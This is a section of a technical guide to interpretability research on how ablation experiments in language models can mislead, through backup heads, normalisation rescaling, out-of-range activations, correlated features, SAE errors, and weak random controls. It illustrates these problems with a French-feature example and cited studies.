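### How ablation can mislead

After an ablation, later blocks may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correct name's score normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57. Removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28,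 because eight backup heads take over.

If the model has a backup way to compute French, the layer-10 latent stays active after the removal. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that the model normally computes French again, when it actually carries it over. Splitting the latent's input into contributions in an unaltered run helps, because the backup is inactive there and contributes nothing. Holding the later blocks at their original outputs prevents any compensation. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply.

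An MLP that responds to either the old French signal or accents causes a similar problem, because removing one leaves the other to activate it. The analyst should remove each alone and then both together. In GPT-2, removing the three main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Some of what looks like compensation after an ablation was already there before it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how models judge whether statements are true. They found the one or two neurons in each model that mattered most and moved their activations in steps from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the step. Of those 68, 52 had already been counteracting the main neurons, and 16 relayed their signal. Removing the main signal also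 removed the opposition to it, which looked like repair.

The same stepwise removal works for the French feature. If the feature is carried over, the input to the layer-10 latent should be 1.67, 0.83 and 0 with none, half and all of the old component removed, compared with 1.67, 1.37 and 1.07 if it is computed again. If a backup switches on only after a large loss, the input will not change linearly with the amount removed.

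Normalisation can also hide the effect of removing a component. Removal usually shortens the stream, so the next normalisation step scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this rescaling could make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on the output. Ahmad and colleagues, using a different task and measure, attributed to rescaling at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Holding the normalisation scale at its original value controls for this.

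An ablation can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often do this. For example, if English text normally has a value of 0.3 along the French direction, setting that component to zero can push activations out of range. It is better to use the value from a matched English token, and better still to move towards that value in small steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and altered activations. It also notes that a patch can act through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. If the response to small steps doesn't fit the response to the full replacement,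 the analyst shouldn't rely on the full replacement.

Correlated features are harder to deal with because ablating French may partly remove them too. Suppose accents have the direction (0.50, 0, 0.87). Removing everything along the French direction, (1, 0, 0), shortens the accent signal from 1 to 0.87. A neuron that computes French from accents may then stop firing, which would make a recomputed feature look carried over. Subtracting only the French latent's contribution avoids much of this damage. The analyst can also apply the full removal to Spanish text with accents, where the French latent is inactive. Any large effect there comes from removing something other than French.

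The SAEs add their own errors, both in choosing what to remove and in measuring the result. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* removed latents from vision models, then removed their matches in an SAE trained from another seed. It counted an ablation as reproduced if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of ablations were reproduced. Removing latents with similar decoder directions could still have different effects, because the matched latents could fire on different parts of an image or at different strengths.

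The analyst should repeat the French removal with a second layer-8 SAE and measure the result with a second layer-10 SAE. If the French latent has split in the second dictionary, it may take several latents to replace it. It also helps to measure the latent's input and the labelled French direction at layer 10, because in a TopK SAE an ablation can switch the French latent off by making other latents stronger, even if its own input hasn't changed.

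Finally, removing any vector of the same length might have a similar effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tried to stop models from revealing memorised personal information by pushing against SAE latents. In 17 of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information they tested, the intervention seemed to work because it made the information less probable. Only one combination passed when they also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking and both effects to be at least five times those of a random direction of the same length.

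The random directions should come from the same dictionary as well as from the whole space. For names at layer 8 of Llama, the latent Lee and colleagues selected had a larger effect than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, but a smaller effect than 14 of 20 random decoder directions from the same SAE, scaled to the same length.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) goes further by building its controls from latents active on the same input, added in random order until the vector to be removed has the right length. Specific latents can pass such tests. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), removing latents tied to a single token did more damage than removing other latents of similar strength at the same positions, even among the weakest quarter.

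For the French latent, the analyst could remove 20 such control vectors at layer 8, one at a time, and measure the layer-10 latent's input after each removal. If removing the French latent lowers that input from 1.67 to 0.1 and no control lowers it below 1.4, the size of the disturbance is unlikely to explain the drop. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, so a survey of many latents would need far more controls for each.
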